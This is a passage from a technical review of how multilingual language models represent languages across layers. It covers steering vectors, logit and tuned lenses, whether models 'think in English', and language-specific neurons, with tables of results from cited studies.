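A small example shows what a falling cosine means. Suppose that in an early layer, the French vector is (2, 1, 0) and the German vector is (2, 0, 1), both measured from the English mean. The first value is the difference from English that the two languages share, and the second and third are specific to French and German. The cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. If the language-specific values grow from 1 to 5 in a late layer, the cosine falls to 4/29, or about 0.14. The early layer in this example already distinguishes French from German, but it distinguishes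 both from English more strongly.

Real vectors seem to behave this way. Kirtane and Huang computed vectors from English to 19 other languages at layer 10 of the same model. Even the vectors for Basque and Turkish, which belong to different families, had a cosine similarity of 0.86. The most similar pairs were Hindi and Urdu (0.98) and Catalan and Galician (0.97). Hindi and Urdu are closely related but written in different scripts, so the vectors at this layer reflect more than the script.

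Some groupings are harder to explain by common ancestry. Bulgarian was closest to Greek, and one cluster contained Arabic, Thai, Swahili and Vietnamese. Sterz and colleagues found that, in the last layer, Llama 3.1 placed Chinese near Japanese, which shares many of its characters, while Qwen2.5 placed it near Hindi, Bengali and Tamil. The four Romance languages grouped together in all three models they tested.

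Kirtane and Huang then tested whether a vector is specific to its language. On their maths problems, they compared steering with four vectors: the right language's, the most similar language's, the least similar language's, and a random vector of the same length. Without steering, Llama solved 61.0% of the problems.

| Vector | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Own language | 65.9% |
| Most similar language | 63.6% |
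| Random | 62.4% |
| Least similar language | 62.1% |

The random vectors also raised scores by 1.4 points, probably because the researchers chose the best layer and strength for each vector on separate validation problems and used no steering when none helped. About 3.4 of the 4.9 points gained therefore come from the vector's direction. Judging by the scores, each language had only 84 test problems, so the differences between individual languages are mostly noise.

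### Changing the language a model reads

Unlike *CLaS-Bench*, the experiment with maths problems doesn't try to change the language of the answer. The prompt contains six worked examples in English, followed by a problem in another language. Kirtane and Huang add the language vector only to the tokens of the examples, aiming to make them resemble examples in the language of the problem.

Steering was nearly as accurate as translating the examples. The model solved 65.9% of the problems with steering and 66.1% when it first translated the examples into the problem's language, which took an extra 324 tokens per question. With original examples in the right language, it solved 68.2%. The vectors also carried over between tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, vectors from a task about whether one sentence implies another raised accuracy on the maths problems from 73.6% to 77.0%, slightly more than vectors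 from the maths problems (76.5%).

The intervention worked best in early layers. Of layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, layer 5 most often performed best on the validation problems for the two maths datasets, and layer 10 performed best for 11 of 14 languages on the sentence task. This fits the purpose of the intervention, which has to change the language of the examples before the model finishes processing them in its early layers.

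### Which layer to steer

Changing the output language also works in early layers. In *CLaS-Bench*, a step of length 1 was enough to score above 80 in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Later layers needed longer steps. A step of length 5 worked best around layer 20 but badly damaged the text when applied in an early layer. In Aya Expanse 8B, a step of length 10 at layer 4 worked best.

The growing gap between languages probably explains part of this pattern. If the distance between language means increases with depth, as in the four-word example, then a short step can reach the target language's mean in an early layer but falls short in a later one, while a long step overshoots in an early layer.

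In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested steering at four depths and five strengths in two Llama and two Qwen models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. At the latest layer they tested, scores were close to zero in all four models at every strength. The best layers for steering language were earlier than those for steering towards short answers or compliance with harmful requests.

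Steering can work best before the late layers, even though language-specific structure is strongest there. Separability peaks where the difference between languages is largest, but the best layer for steering depends on what the rest of the network does with the change. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, a vector added at layer 5 stays there unless later layers cancel it. All the layers above can respond to it and adjust word choice, grammar and word order to match. On this view, the strong language signal near the output is partly a result of the weaker signal below it.

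At the very end, there are no layers left to respond. Suppose a researcher adds the vector after the last layer. Ignoring the normalisation that many models apply before the output matrix U, the scores become

U(h + a·v) = Uh + a·Uv

The second term is the same in every context, so it raises the scores of English words in general but can't help the model choose the English word that fits. That choice has to come from Uh, which the network has computed for a French continuation. If a is small, the French word still scores highest. If a is large, the second term outweighs the first, and the model produces the same few English words regardless of the sentence. Sterz and colleagues did have to rule out settings that made a model repeat a word or phrase of the target language.

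*CLaS-Bench* found that answer quality stayed stable in late layers even with strong steering, while *Steering the Language Axis* found that very strong steering in late layers often produces broken text. These findings may be compatible. The judge in *CLaS-Bench* would give a high relevance score to an answer whose language hadn't changed, so stable quality may partly mean that the steering was too weak to change the language.

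*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues more generally that a small change can reliably switch the language only at depths where cross-lingual alignment and language separability are balanced. Alignment gives the layers above the shared structure that supports writing in any language, and separability provides a distinct direction to push in.

The rule favours layers between the extremes, but an experiment by Sterz and colleagues fits it less well. They steered Qwen2.5-7B in all 28 layers at once, then left out one layer at a time. Leaving out layer 1 or 2 hurt steering most, followed by layers 22 to 27, and leaving out a middle layer hurt least. Because the other layers were still being steered, the experiment measures what each layer contributes that the others can't replace, not which layer would work best alone. *Steering the Language Axis* found that the best single layer depends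 on the model, the pair of languages and even the direction, with a general pull towards English.

### Limits in generated text

Marinov and colleagues added their language directions to the vector from which a model predicts the next token. As they added the directions more strongly, the odds shifted steadily from a word in one language to its translation in the other. Control over longer generated text was limited and depended heavily on the context and on how the tokeniser split the words. The formula for the last layer predicts the steady shift, so the shift is weak evidence that a direction can control an answer.

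Steering inside the network works much better, but an answer in the right language may still be wrong. Sterz and colleagues asked questions in seven languages and requested answers in a different language. They measured the share of lines in the requested language and the share of correct answers, counting answers in the wrong language as incorrect. They also tested a trained version of their method, which adds a small correction learned from 4,400 translated prompts and answers.

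| Model | Measure | No steering | Language vectors | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right language | 33.1% | 93.7% | 91.4% |
| | Correct answers | 16.6% | 25.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Right language | 58.0% | 88.1% | 90.9% |
| | Correct answers | 27.8% | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Right language | 35.7% | 76.1% | 83.0% |
| | Correct answers | 17.9% | 27.4% | 29.4% |

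When the question and answer are in different languages, training adds little to the simple difference of vectors in controlling the language of the answers. In Llama, though, the trained version got far more questions right, so Sterz and colleagues' conclusion that training adds little in this setting does not hold for accuracy there.

The results for English answers suggest that the vectors themselves lowered Llama's accuracy. With steering, 98.7% of its lines were in English, but only 34.9% of its answers to questions in other languages were correct. Without steering, it answered 67.0% of English questions correctly in English. The language of the questions may explain some of this gap, but Qwen2.5, which mostly answered in English without steering, did about as well on questions in other languages (60.8%) as on English ones (59.5%). The trained version of the Llama method reached 53.1%.

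Sterz and colleagues also report that steering changed Llama's accuracy on a translated multiple-choice exam by at most 0.4 points. This suggests that steering does little harm to the model's knowledge, but it is weak evidence about its writing, because the model only had to output the letter of an answer.

In one of the paper's examples, Llama was asked in German for the star closest to Earth and told to answer in French. It answered in German, naming Proxima Centauri. With steering, it answered in French and correctly named the Sun, but the sentence began "Le prochain astre le plus proche", roughly "the next closest star". The German question contains a form of *nächste*, which can mean either "next" or "nearest", so the odd French may be a trace of the German that the vector failed to remove.

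## Reading the middle layers as words

Steering experiments test what happens when researchers change the middle layers, but they don't show which language, if any, those layers favour when left alone. To find out, researchers multiply a middle-layer activation by the model's output matrix and see which words score highest. In models trained mostly on English, these are often English words, even when the input is French and the output is Chinese. Other methods can point to a different language in the same activations, which weakens the apparent support for the popular claim that such models think in English.

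### The logit lens

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced this technique, the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a model's final scores depend on the activation at layer k plus whatever the later layers add:

scores = U · norm(hₖ + later additions)

where U is the output matrix and norm is the rescaling that many models apply before it. The logit lens drops the later additions:

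LogitLens(hₖ) = softmax(U · norm(hₖ))

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at layer k. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the first layers often gave nonsense, while later layers gave plausible guesses that often came close to the final prediction long before the last layer.

The architecture doesn't guarantee that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the output. A network could rotate every activation at each layer and still compute the same output, and the lens would then give nonsense in the middle layers. *interpreting GPT* offers two reasons why GPT-2 keeps the same coordinates. A layer that adds to its input can easily leave it unchanged, and the usual training penalty on large parameters favours many small changes over a few big ones. The post also warns that the lens shows only part of what an activation contains.

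The lens works badly in some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) reports that in BLOOM and in OPT 125M, a small Meta model, the lens's top token was often the one the model had just read, in more than half the layers. The lens can also favour certain words regardless of context. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021, the average lens prediction differed from the average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. If the words the lens favours are English, it will give English for any text.

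### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues trained a correction for each layer, which they call the tuned lens:

TunedLensₖ(hₖ) = LogitLens(Aₖhₖ + bₖ)

They keep the model fixed and adjust the matrix Aₖ and the vector bₖ to minimise

Σ p · log(p / q)

averaged over a large sample of text, where p is the model's final probability for a token, q is the lens's probability, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token much better.

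This objective can hide a latent language. If a middle layer favours English and the model then writes Chinese, training pushes the lens to predict Chinese at the middle layer too. Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens for this reason.

A made-up activation with three numbers shows how the output-language signal disappears. The first number represents meaning (positive for "flower"), the second favors English words if positive and Chinese words if negative, and the third represents the output language (1 for English, −1 for Chinese). The output matrix's row is (1, 0.5, 0) for *flower* and (0.6, −1, 0) for 花, so the third number has no effect on either word's score.

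In a prompt that calls for Chinese, a middle-layer activation might be (3, 0, −1). *Flower* scores 3 and 花 scores 1.8, so the logit lens gives *flower* 77% of the probability that the two words share. A tuned lens can learn to double the third number and move it to second place, giving (3, −2, 0). *Flower* then scores 2 and 花 scores 3.8, which gives 花 86%. When the output language is English, the activation is (3, 0, 1), the same correction gives (3, 2, 0), and *flower* scores higher. The tuned lens predicts the right word in both cases, but in the Chinese case its result no longer shows that the middle-layer activation scored *flower* higher.

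### Llama-2 between French and Chinese

Wendler and colleagues designed prompts for which the next token is obvious and belongs to only one language. This rules out many tokens, such as *an*, which is common in English, French and German. The researchers chose 139 Chinese words from Llama-2's vocabulary, mostly nouns, that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. They translated these words into German, French and Russian and dropped any translation that began with the same token as the English word, which left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

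The *fleur* prompt comes from Wendler and colleagues' translation task, which gives four example translations first. In two other tasks, the model repeats a word or fills a gap in a sentence. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the last token and recorded the probability of the right word in Chinese (花) and in English (*flower*). For words that can begin with several different tokens, they added up the probabilities of those tokens.

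On the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers, in all three sizes of Llama-2. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply. It then declined while the Chinese word slowly gained, and the Chinese word took over near the end. The researchers divide the 80 layers of the largest model into three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the prediction | Token energy | Dominant language |
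|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41 to 70 | 1 to 2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71 to 80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the lens spreads its probability. An even spread over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would have an entropy of about 15 bits, so the lens gives almost no information in the first phase. An entropy of 1 bit is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens.

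Token energy measures how close an activation h lies to the rows of the output matrix in general:

E(h)² = average of cos²(h, u) / average of cos²(u, u′)

The numerator averages over all rows u, and the denominator averages over all pairs of rows u and u′. An energy of 100% means the activation is as close to the rows as a typical row is. An energy of 20% means the activation's average squared cosine with the rows is 4% of the average between rows, and 30% means 9%. So even at the end of the network, most of an activation has little to do with the choice of the next word.

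The energy is the main evidence that Llama-2 does not translate *fleur* into English and then work from the English word. If it did, the activation should approach the output rows in the English phase, as it does when the model is about to write Chinese. Instead, it stays as far from them as in the first phase, where the lens gives almost nothing.

Wendler and colleagues therefore propose that the middle layers work in a "concept space" that lies nearer to English words than to Chinese ones. The invented activation (3, 0, −1) is also nearer to the English word. Its second number is 0, so it leans towards neither language, but *flower* still scores higher than 花 because the meaning value counts for more in the row for *flower*. English makes up 89.7% of Llama-2's training data and Chinese 0.13%, which could explain the bias towards English. In the last phase, the model turns the concept into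 a word of the output language and discards the information it no longer needs.

The English-first pattern did not hold when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, as the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenisation is the cause, because all of their Chinese words are single tokens, against 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones. The detour through English may be weaker where a language has its own tokens. But this explanation is doubtful, because Estonian behaved much like Chinese on the repetition task even though only one of its 99 words was a single token. Translation into Estonian followed the usual pattern. On the gap-filling task, the smallest Llama-2 never got the Estonian word right, although the lens sometimes showed the correct English word in the middle layers. Mistral-7B,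 from a French company, gave the same results as Llama-2 for Chinese.

### The semantic hub hypothesis

Single words in artificial prompts are a narrow test. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) extended the test to ordinary text, code, images and sound. They hypothesize that a model maps inputs with the same meaning, whatever their form, to nearby activations in its middle layers. If one language dominated the training data, they also expect the lens to decode these activations as words in that language.

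They first compared 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The cosine similarity of translations exceeded 0.8. Unlike some cosine studies, theirs also subtracted the similarity of unrelated pairs, and translations were clearly more similar than unrelated pairs only in the middle layers. This also held for BLOOM, which has no dominant training language.

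They then ran Llama-3 on Chinese Wikipedia text and applied the logit lens to predict the next token. From about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32, the English translation of the next token was more probable than the Chinese token itself. To extend the measure to whole languages, they estimated how strongly each vocabulary token is associated with each language from its frequency in web text, and combined this with the lens:

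P(language | h) ∝ Σ P(language | token) · P(token | h)

English dominated the middle layers of the Llama models on Chinese text, whereas a model trained mainly on Chinese showed the reverse. BLOOM had no clear middle-layer language, and its highest-scoring tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. BLOOM might therefore have shared layers that correspond to no particular language. But this is weak evidence, because the logit lens already works poorly on BLOOM.

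To check whether models use the shared space, Wu and colleagues steered Llama-3 as it continued Spanish and Chinese texts. They took the activation for "Good" minus the activation for "Bad", or the same difference for the Spanish or Chinese words, and added it at a middle layer. The scores below are the average sentiment of the continuations, where higher is more positive:

| Text | Steering | Vector in the text's language | Vector in English |
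|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (0.143 without steering) | Negative | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| | Positive | 0.175 | 0.159 |
| Chinese (0.178 without steering) | Negative | 0.152 | 0.161 |
| | Positive | 0.153 | 0.179 |

Wu and colleagues describe steering across languages as consistently successful, but the table gives little support for that. The English vectors changed the scores by only 0.001 to 0.017, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.022 to 0.040. The Chinese vector for positive sentiment lowered the score. The English vectors were about as effective as the others mainly because none of the vectors had much effect.

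Their experiment with code is more convincing. Python's `range` function accepts either an end value alone or a start and an end. At layer 17 of Llama-2, the researchers added the output-matrix row for "start" minus the row for "end", multiplied by a constant. With the largest constants, this changed up to 67% of 159 calls from `range(end)` to `range(0, end)`. The later layers therefore respond to the directions that the logit lens uses, at least for English words that are common in programming.

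### Steering with English vectors

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) answer their title's question with a qualified yes. They had four larger models write 720 sentences from prompts in several languages, then checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the logit lens results for earlier layers. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat, the English equivalents of *eau* (water), *lac* (lake) and *soleil* (sun) appeared, but those of *du* and *le* did not.

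More generally, in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B (a Cohere model trained on 23 languages), content words such as nouns and verbs often passed through English, while function words such as prepositions and determiners rarely did. Wendler and colleagues could not have seen this difference because they tested single words, mostly nouns.

Words spelled the same in both languages, such as *water* in Dutch and English, can inflate these counts, but Mandarin avoids the problem. When the models wrote Mandarin, the share of words with an English equivalent in the middle layers was 71% for Google's Gemma-2-27B, 69% for Mixtral-8x22B, 55% for Llama-3.1-70B and 41% for Aya. The order partly follows the number of languages in training, although that doesn't explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama.

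Schut and colleagues then steered the models towards a topic, such as animals, and counted a success if the answer was coherent and contained the target word. Vectors computed from English text generally worked best. Even when the prompt and the answer were both in another language, they worked better than vectors computed from that language. The researchers argue that vectors from every language should work equally well if all languages shared one concept space, so they dispute that view.

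That argument assumes that all the vectors are equally good estimates of the concept. If each vector is the shared concept plus some noise, and the noise is smaller in English because the model has seen far more English text, then English vectors would work best even in a language-neutral space. The result could also follow from the English-biased concept space that Wendler and colleagues proposed, so it is consistent with both views.

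Another of their experiments supports a separation of language and meaning. They mixed the activation for "The capital of Canada is" with the one for the Dutch version of the sentence, in varying proportions:

h = α · h(Dutch) + (1 − α) · h(English)

If each activation is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, the mixture keeps the Ottawa part intact and blends the language parts. Accuracy stayed between the levels for the two languages, while the language of the answer changed. The models tended to answer in English, which Schut and colleagues take as a further sign of an English-centred space.

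### Three methods on the same activations

All these findings rely on the logit lens or on steering. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* applied three methods to the same activations in up to 12 models and 27 languages: the logit lens, a tuned lens, and a Gaussian mixture, which uses no output words at all. The mixture describes the activations of each language at each layer with a bell curve in many dimensions, with mean μ and variances σ², and calculates

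P(language | h) = N(h; μ, σ²) / sum of the same term over all candidate languages

where N is the height of the curve at h. It measures how much an activation resembles those that text in a given language produces, whereas the logit lens measures which language's words score highest. In the invented activation (3, 0, −1), the third number would tell the mixture that the language is Chinese, and the tuned lens would also give Chinese. The logit lens would give English. All three would be correct descriptions of the same three numbers.

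The researchers began with the tasks of Wendler and colleagues, where the right word is known in every language. In translation between two languages other than English, Llama-2-7B gave the English word a fairly high probability over many layers. That probability was lower in Aya-23-8B and lower still in Apertus-8B, a Swiss model trained on many languages. In Apertus-8B, the probability of the word in the target language also rose in earlier layers.

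In a second set of tests, the models read exam questions in ten languages, none of them English. At the middle of each question, the researchers used a lens to generate a short continuation from each layer, and software identified its language. The logit lens produced much more English than it had in the word tasks. The tuned lens, fitted on equal amounts of text in 27 languages, mostly produced the language of the question. In the third quarter of the layers, the mixture also assigned less probability to English and more to the language of the question than the logit lens did. The gap was widest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1.

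The mixture's results also varied from model to model. A pivot here is a case where the most probable language at a layer differs from the language of the question:

| Model | Accuracy on multilingual exam | Mixture's confidence in its top language | Pivots found by the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | Drops near the start, then recovers | To English and to other languages |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | High at nearly every layer | Few confident ones |
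| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | Drops near the start, then recovers | A temporary rise in pivots to English |
| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | Low until a rise in the late layers | Almost all to languages other than English |

OLMo-2 is an English-centred model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the entry for its pivots comes from a separate test on translated sentences. Its pattern is quite unlike Llama-2's, although both models were trained mostly on English, so the amount of multilingual training alone can't predict the pattern. Neither the subject of the questions nor instruction tuning made much difference, although the researchers had expected instruction tuning to increase the share of English.

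The researchers fitted the mixture after the same reduction to 98% of the variance, which Holmström and colleagues found can discard almost all the information about language. This step may partly explain why languages appear mixed in the early layers of Llama-2 and Aya, since linear probes identify the input language at all layers of other Llama models.

### How the readings change during training

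*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* also compared the methods during the training of OLMo-2-7B and Apertus-8B, the two model families with public intermediate checkpoints. The researchers tested ten checkpoints of each model, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion training tokens, on translated sentences in 21 languages.

In OLMo-2, the mixture's confidence was high from the first checkpoint onward, while the logit lens's confidence rose over the first 20 to 30% of training. The researchers also counted confident pivots, in which a language other than the text's had a probability of at least 0.6. These were rare with the mixture but moderately common with the logit lens, where they slowly increased. This fits a model that separates languages early but keeps a bias towards English in its output words.

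In Apertus, the results of both methods changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of training. Afterwards, both methods assigned their top language a probability of around 0.9 in the late layers, but they still disagreed about which language it was. Agreement stayed low throughout training in both models, so incomplete training does not explain the disagreement. Most of the changes during training occurred in the last quarter of the layers.

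### Do the models think in English?

There is no ground truth for a model's latent language, so this comparison can't show which method is right. It does show that a claim like "the model works in English at layer 20" is incomplete without the method used. An English result from the logit lens means that English words would score highest if the remaining layers did nothing. It doesn't establish that the layer's computation uses English, or even that the layer no longer represents the other languages.

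More elaborate lenses don't remove the problem. The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced, replaces the later layers with one matrix:

JacobianLensₖ(hₖ) = softmax(U · norm(Jₖhₖ))

The matrix Jₖ records how small changes at layer k shift the final activations of the current and later tokens, averaged over a thousand texts. It isn't trained to reproduce the model's prediction, so it avoids the tuned lens's main problem, but it still depends on which texts are used. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text for Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, while lenses fitted on different samples of the same language disagreed on at most 10% of prompts.

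The invented activation suggests why. Its third number is always 1 in purely English text, so a lens fitted on that text can't learn that this number distinguishes the languages. The lens might add a constant bias towards English, and it would then give *flower* for the Chinese prompt too.

The meaning was more stable than the language: the two lenses' top words often expressed the same idea in different languages. He and colleagues split the rows of the output matrix into components shared by related words, then checked which component contributed most to each lens's top word. At one layer, the English and Chinese lenses had the same top component for up to 78% of prompts in Ministral, and the English and German lenses did for 81% in Qwen3.5-9B.

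The English bias in the middle layers is only partly an effect of the lens. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used activation patching to show that Gemma-3, Qwen3.5 and Llama-3.1 default to English in the middle layers and settle on a specific other language later. The evidence for shared meaning is broader, because *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* found a common middle space whatever the proportion of English in training. The best-supported view is therefore close to Wendler and colleagues' original one: the middle layers hold concepts that languages share, and in models trained mostly on English these concepts lie closer to English words.

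The lens results also help explain why late layers are often described as language-specific. In Llama-2-70B, the output language dominates only from layer 71, a relative depth of 0.89. But the logit lens measures only the directions that affect the next word, and the model can store the output language in other directions at much earlier layers.

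## Finding the neurons and features tied to a language

The logit lens shows only how a layer would affect the next word. To find which parts of a layer handle a particular language, researchers record the activity of individual neurons, or train a second, simpler model that splits activations into interpretable features. Most studies find parts that respond to one language near both the bottom and the top of the network, but *CLaS-Bench* finds them mostly near the top. Even if a neuron that responds only to French appears in a late layer, the model may already represent the text as French in earlier layers.

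### Three ways to find language-specific neurons

Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and contains thousands of neurons. A neuron turns the token's vector into a number (its activation), multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. The smallest Llama-2 model has about 352,000 neurons. A language-specific neuron is active mostly on text in one language or a few.

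Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a test that many later studies adopted, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages through a model and recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero. If pₖ is that share for language k, the entropy is

p′ₖ = pₖ / (sum of p over all languages)

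LAPE = −Σₖ p′ₖ log p′ₖ

Suppose a neuron is active on 54% of French tokens, 3% of English tokens and 3% of German tokens. Dividing each share by their sum, 0.60, gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, which have an entropy of 0.39 (using natural logarithms). The entropy ranges from 0 for a neuron active in only one language to log 3, or 1.10, for a neuron equally active in all three.

A neuron active on 0.54% of French tokens and 0.03% of the others would also score 0.39, although it is almost never active. Tang and colleagues therefore kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and assigned a neuron to a language only if its share for that language was above the 95th percentile of all shares. In the largest Llama-2 this threshold was 0.515, so the first example neuron would count as French.

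The 1% cut largely fixes the number of neurons in advance, so their distribution over the layers is more informative than the total. Which neurons are selected also depends on the languages sampled. Tang and colleagues included Spanish but not Portuguese, so a neuron that responds equally to both would look specific to Spanish. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that even a neuron shared by several languages in the sample counts as specific to them if its entropy is low enough.

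Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, treated each neuron as a classifier. They took 500 texts in each of six languages, averaged a neuron's activation over each text, and ranked all 3,000 texts by that average. A neuron's score for French, for example, is the average precision of this ranking, which is 1 if all the French texts come first and about 0.17 if the ranking is unrelated to French. For each language, they kept the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons.

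The low-scoring neurons matter because a neuron can also signal French by becoming less active. The entropy test would miss such a neuron, because one that is equally active in six of seven languages and inactive in French has an entropy of 1.79, close to the maximum of 1.95.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, measured a neuron's effect instead of its activity. They set the neuron's parameters to zero and calculated how far the layer's output vector moved:

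importance = ‖output without the neuron − output with the neuron‖

A neuron belongs to a language if its importance exceeds a threshold for every text in a sample of that language. This definition doesn't involve comparing languages, so it can also include neurons that are important for all of them.

### Where the neurons lie

| Study | Model | Layers with language-specific neurons |
|---|---|---|
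| Tang and colleagues | Llama-2-70B (80 layers) | About 7,000 in layer 2, about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47, over 1,000 in each of the last four |
| Kojima and colleagues | Llama-2 (7B and 13B), BLOOM, and Meta's multilingual XGLM | Mostly the first and last few |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mistral-7B (32 layers) | Similar numbers throughout the feed-forward networks, fewer in the middle for attention |
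| *CLaS-Bench* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (32 layers) | Mostly layers 24 to 28, with a sharp increase from layer 16 |

Tang and colleagues explain their pattern by proposing that the bottom layers need many language-specific neurons to bring different languages into a shared space, and that the top layers need them to turn meaning back into words. As support, they report that the similarity between translations is high in layers with few of these neurons, but this is raw similarity, which can follow the same curve for unrelated sentences.

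*CLaS-Bench* used the same entropy test, so its different result must come from the model, the languages or the details of the selection. The model alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* found language-specific neurons mainly in the first and last few layers of Llama-3-8B, a closely related model.

The number of languages may explain part of the difference. In the sample of Tang and colleagues, a low-layer neuron that responds to letter patterns common in Romance languages would be active in French and Spanish, with an entropy of 0.69. *CLaS-Bench* also includes Italian, Portuguese and Romanian, which would raise the entropy to 1.61 and could push the neuron out of the selection. A late neuron that helps choose specifically Spanish words would have a low entropy in both samples. On this view, a larger set of languages removes early neurons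 that respond to features several languages share.

Some evidence suggests that neurons in the first layers respond to surface features. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* found far fewer language-specific neurons in these layers for Dutch and Italian than for Japanese and Korean, which look much less like English. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which applies the entropy test to neurons and sparse features, reaches a similar conclusion.

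English is an exception in most of this work. Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in Llama-2-70B, against 4,980 to 6,154 for each of the other six languages. They suggest that the dominant training language needs fewer neurons of its own.

### Switching the neurons off and on

Tang and colleagues set one language's neurons to zero in Llama-2-70B and asked GPT-4 to rate the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10:

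| Neurons set to zero | French | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 3.51 | 4.30 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.22 | 3.35 | 4.18 | 2.99 |
| French | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.69 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.51 | 2.56 |
| Chinese | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| Japanese | 3.69 | 3.07 | 3.21 | 1.84 |

The model did worst in each language when that language's own neurons were removed, and removing random neurons made little difference. But French answers were almost as bad without the Spanish neurons as without the French ones, so many of these neurons serve related languages. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons. Without its Chinese neurons, the model answered a question written in simplified characters with a mixture of traditional characters and English. The removal seems to have damaged the model's use of simplified characters rather than its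 Chinese as a whole.

Zhao and colleagues reported a larger effect. Deactivating about 0.13% of the neurons in Vicuna, a chat model based on Llama-2, lowered its average summarisation score across four languages from 26.6 to 0.37. Deactivating the same number of random neurons left it at 26.7. This shows that the model needs these neurons, but not that they are specific to a language.

Their reading comprehension tests give a better idea of how language-specific the neurons are. Deactivating the selected neurons in Vicuna's lowest layers lowered scores by 7.9 points in other languages and only 0.5 in English. In the middle layers, it lowered scores by about 15 points in both. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model solves tasks in English in the middle layers, which would explain why English scores fell as much as the rest. A simpler explanation is that the middle-layer neurons are used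 for every language, since their selection method doesn't exclude such neurons.

Their retraining experiment raises the same doubt. They retrained only the selected neurons of Mistral-7B on 400 documents per language, and average scores on four tasks rose from 32.7 to 34.9 in Vietnamese and from 15.1 to 16.9 in Swahili. Retraining random neurons didn't help. But English scores also rose, from 41.1 to 44.6, without any English documents, which is hard to explain if the neurons are specific to other languages. According to *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Mondal and colleagues later found that retraining only language-specific neurons was not enough to improve performance across languages.

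Kojima and colleagues tested whether these neurons could steer a model toward a language. For each target language, they fixed the 2,000 selected neurons at their median values for text in that language, then had the models generate text without a prompt. Averaged over six languages, the share of texts in the target language rose from 9% to 88% in the smallest XGLM and from 12% to 93% in a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters, but only from 15% to 36% in the smallest Llama-2. Both the high-scoring and the low-scoring neurons mattered. In BLOOM, fixing only the high-scoring neurons produced Chinese in 1% of texts, while fixing only the low-scoring ones did so in 89%.

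Fixing language neurons worked much better in Llama-2 when the prompt asked for a translation into "a target language" without naming one. With that prompt, fixing the German neurons raised the share of German output from 0 to 66%. When the prompt named German, fixing the Spanish, French, Chinese or Japanese neurons changed the language in at most 3% of cases. One exception was a request for Japanese, where fixing the Chinese neurons turned 96% of the output into Chinese. An explicit instruction evidently outweighs most of these neurons in Llama-2, so they only partly determine the output language.

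Later work has mostly refined these methods. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) first discards neurons that are only weakly active in every language, then keeps the 1 to 5% with the lowest entropy. In *CLaS-Bench*, steering with entropy-selected neurons scored 80.1, a few points below steering with differences between language means. Neuron steering worked better when the researchers switched off other languages' neurons as well as activating the target's.

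### Neurons that move activations between languages

Measuring a neuron's activity or deactivating it shows whether it matters to a language, but not what it does. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* proposes that some neurons in the lower layers move activations from a language-specific region into a shared one (type 1), and that some in the upper layers move them back into a language's own region (type 2).

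The researchers represent each region by its centre. The centre for French is the French language mean at that layer, and the centre of the shared region is the average of English activations and their French translations. They then check whether a neuron's output moves an activation closer to the relevant centre C:

score = average over sentences of [cos(h + αv, C) − cos(h, C)]

where h is the vector just before the layer's feed-forward network, α is the neuron's activation and v is its output vector.

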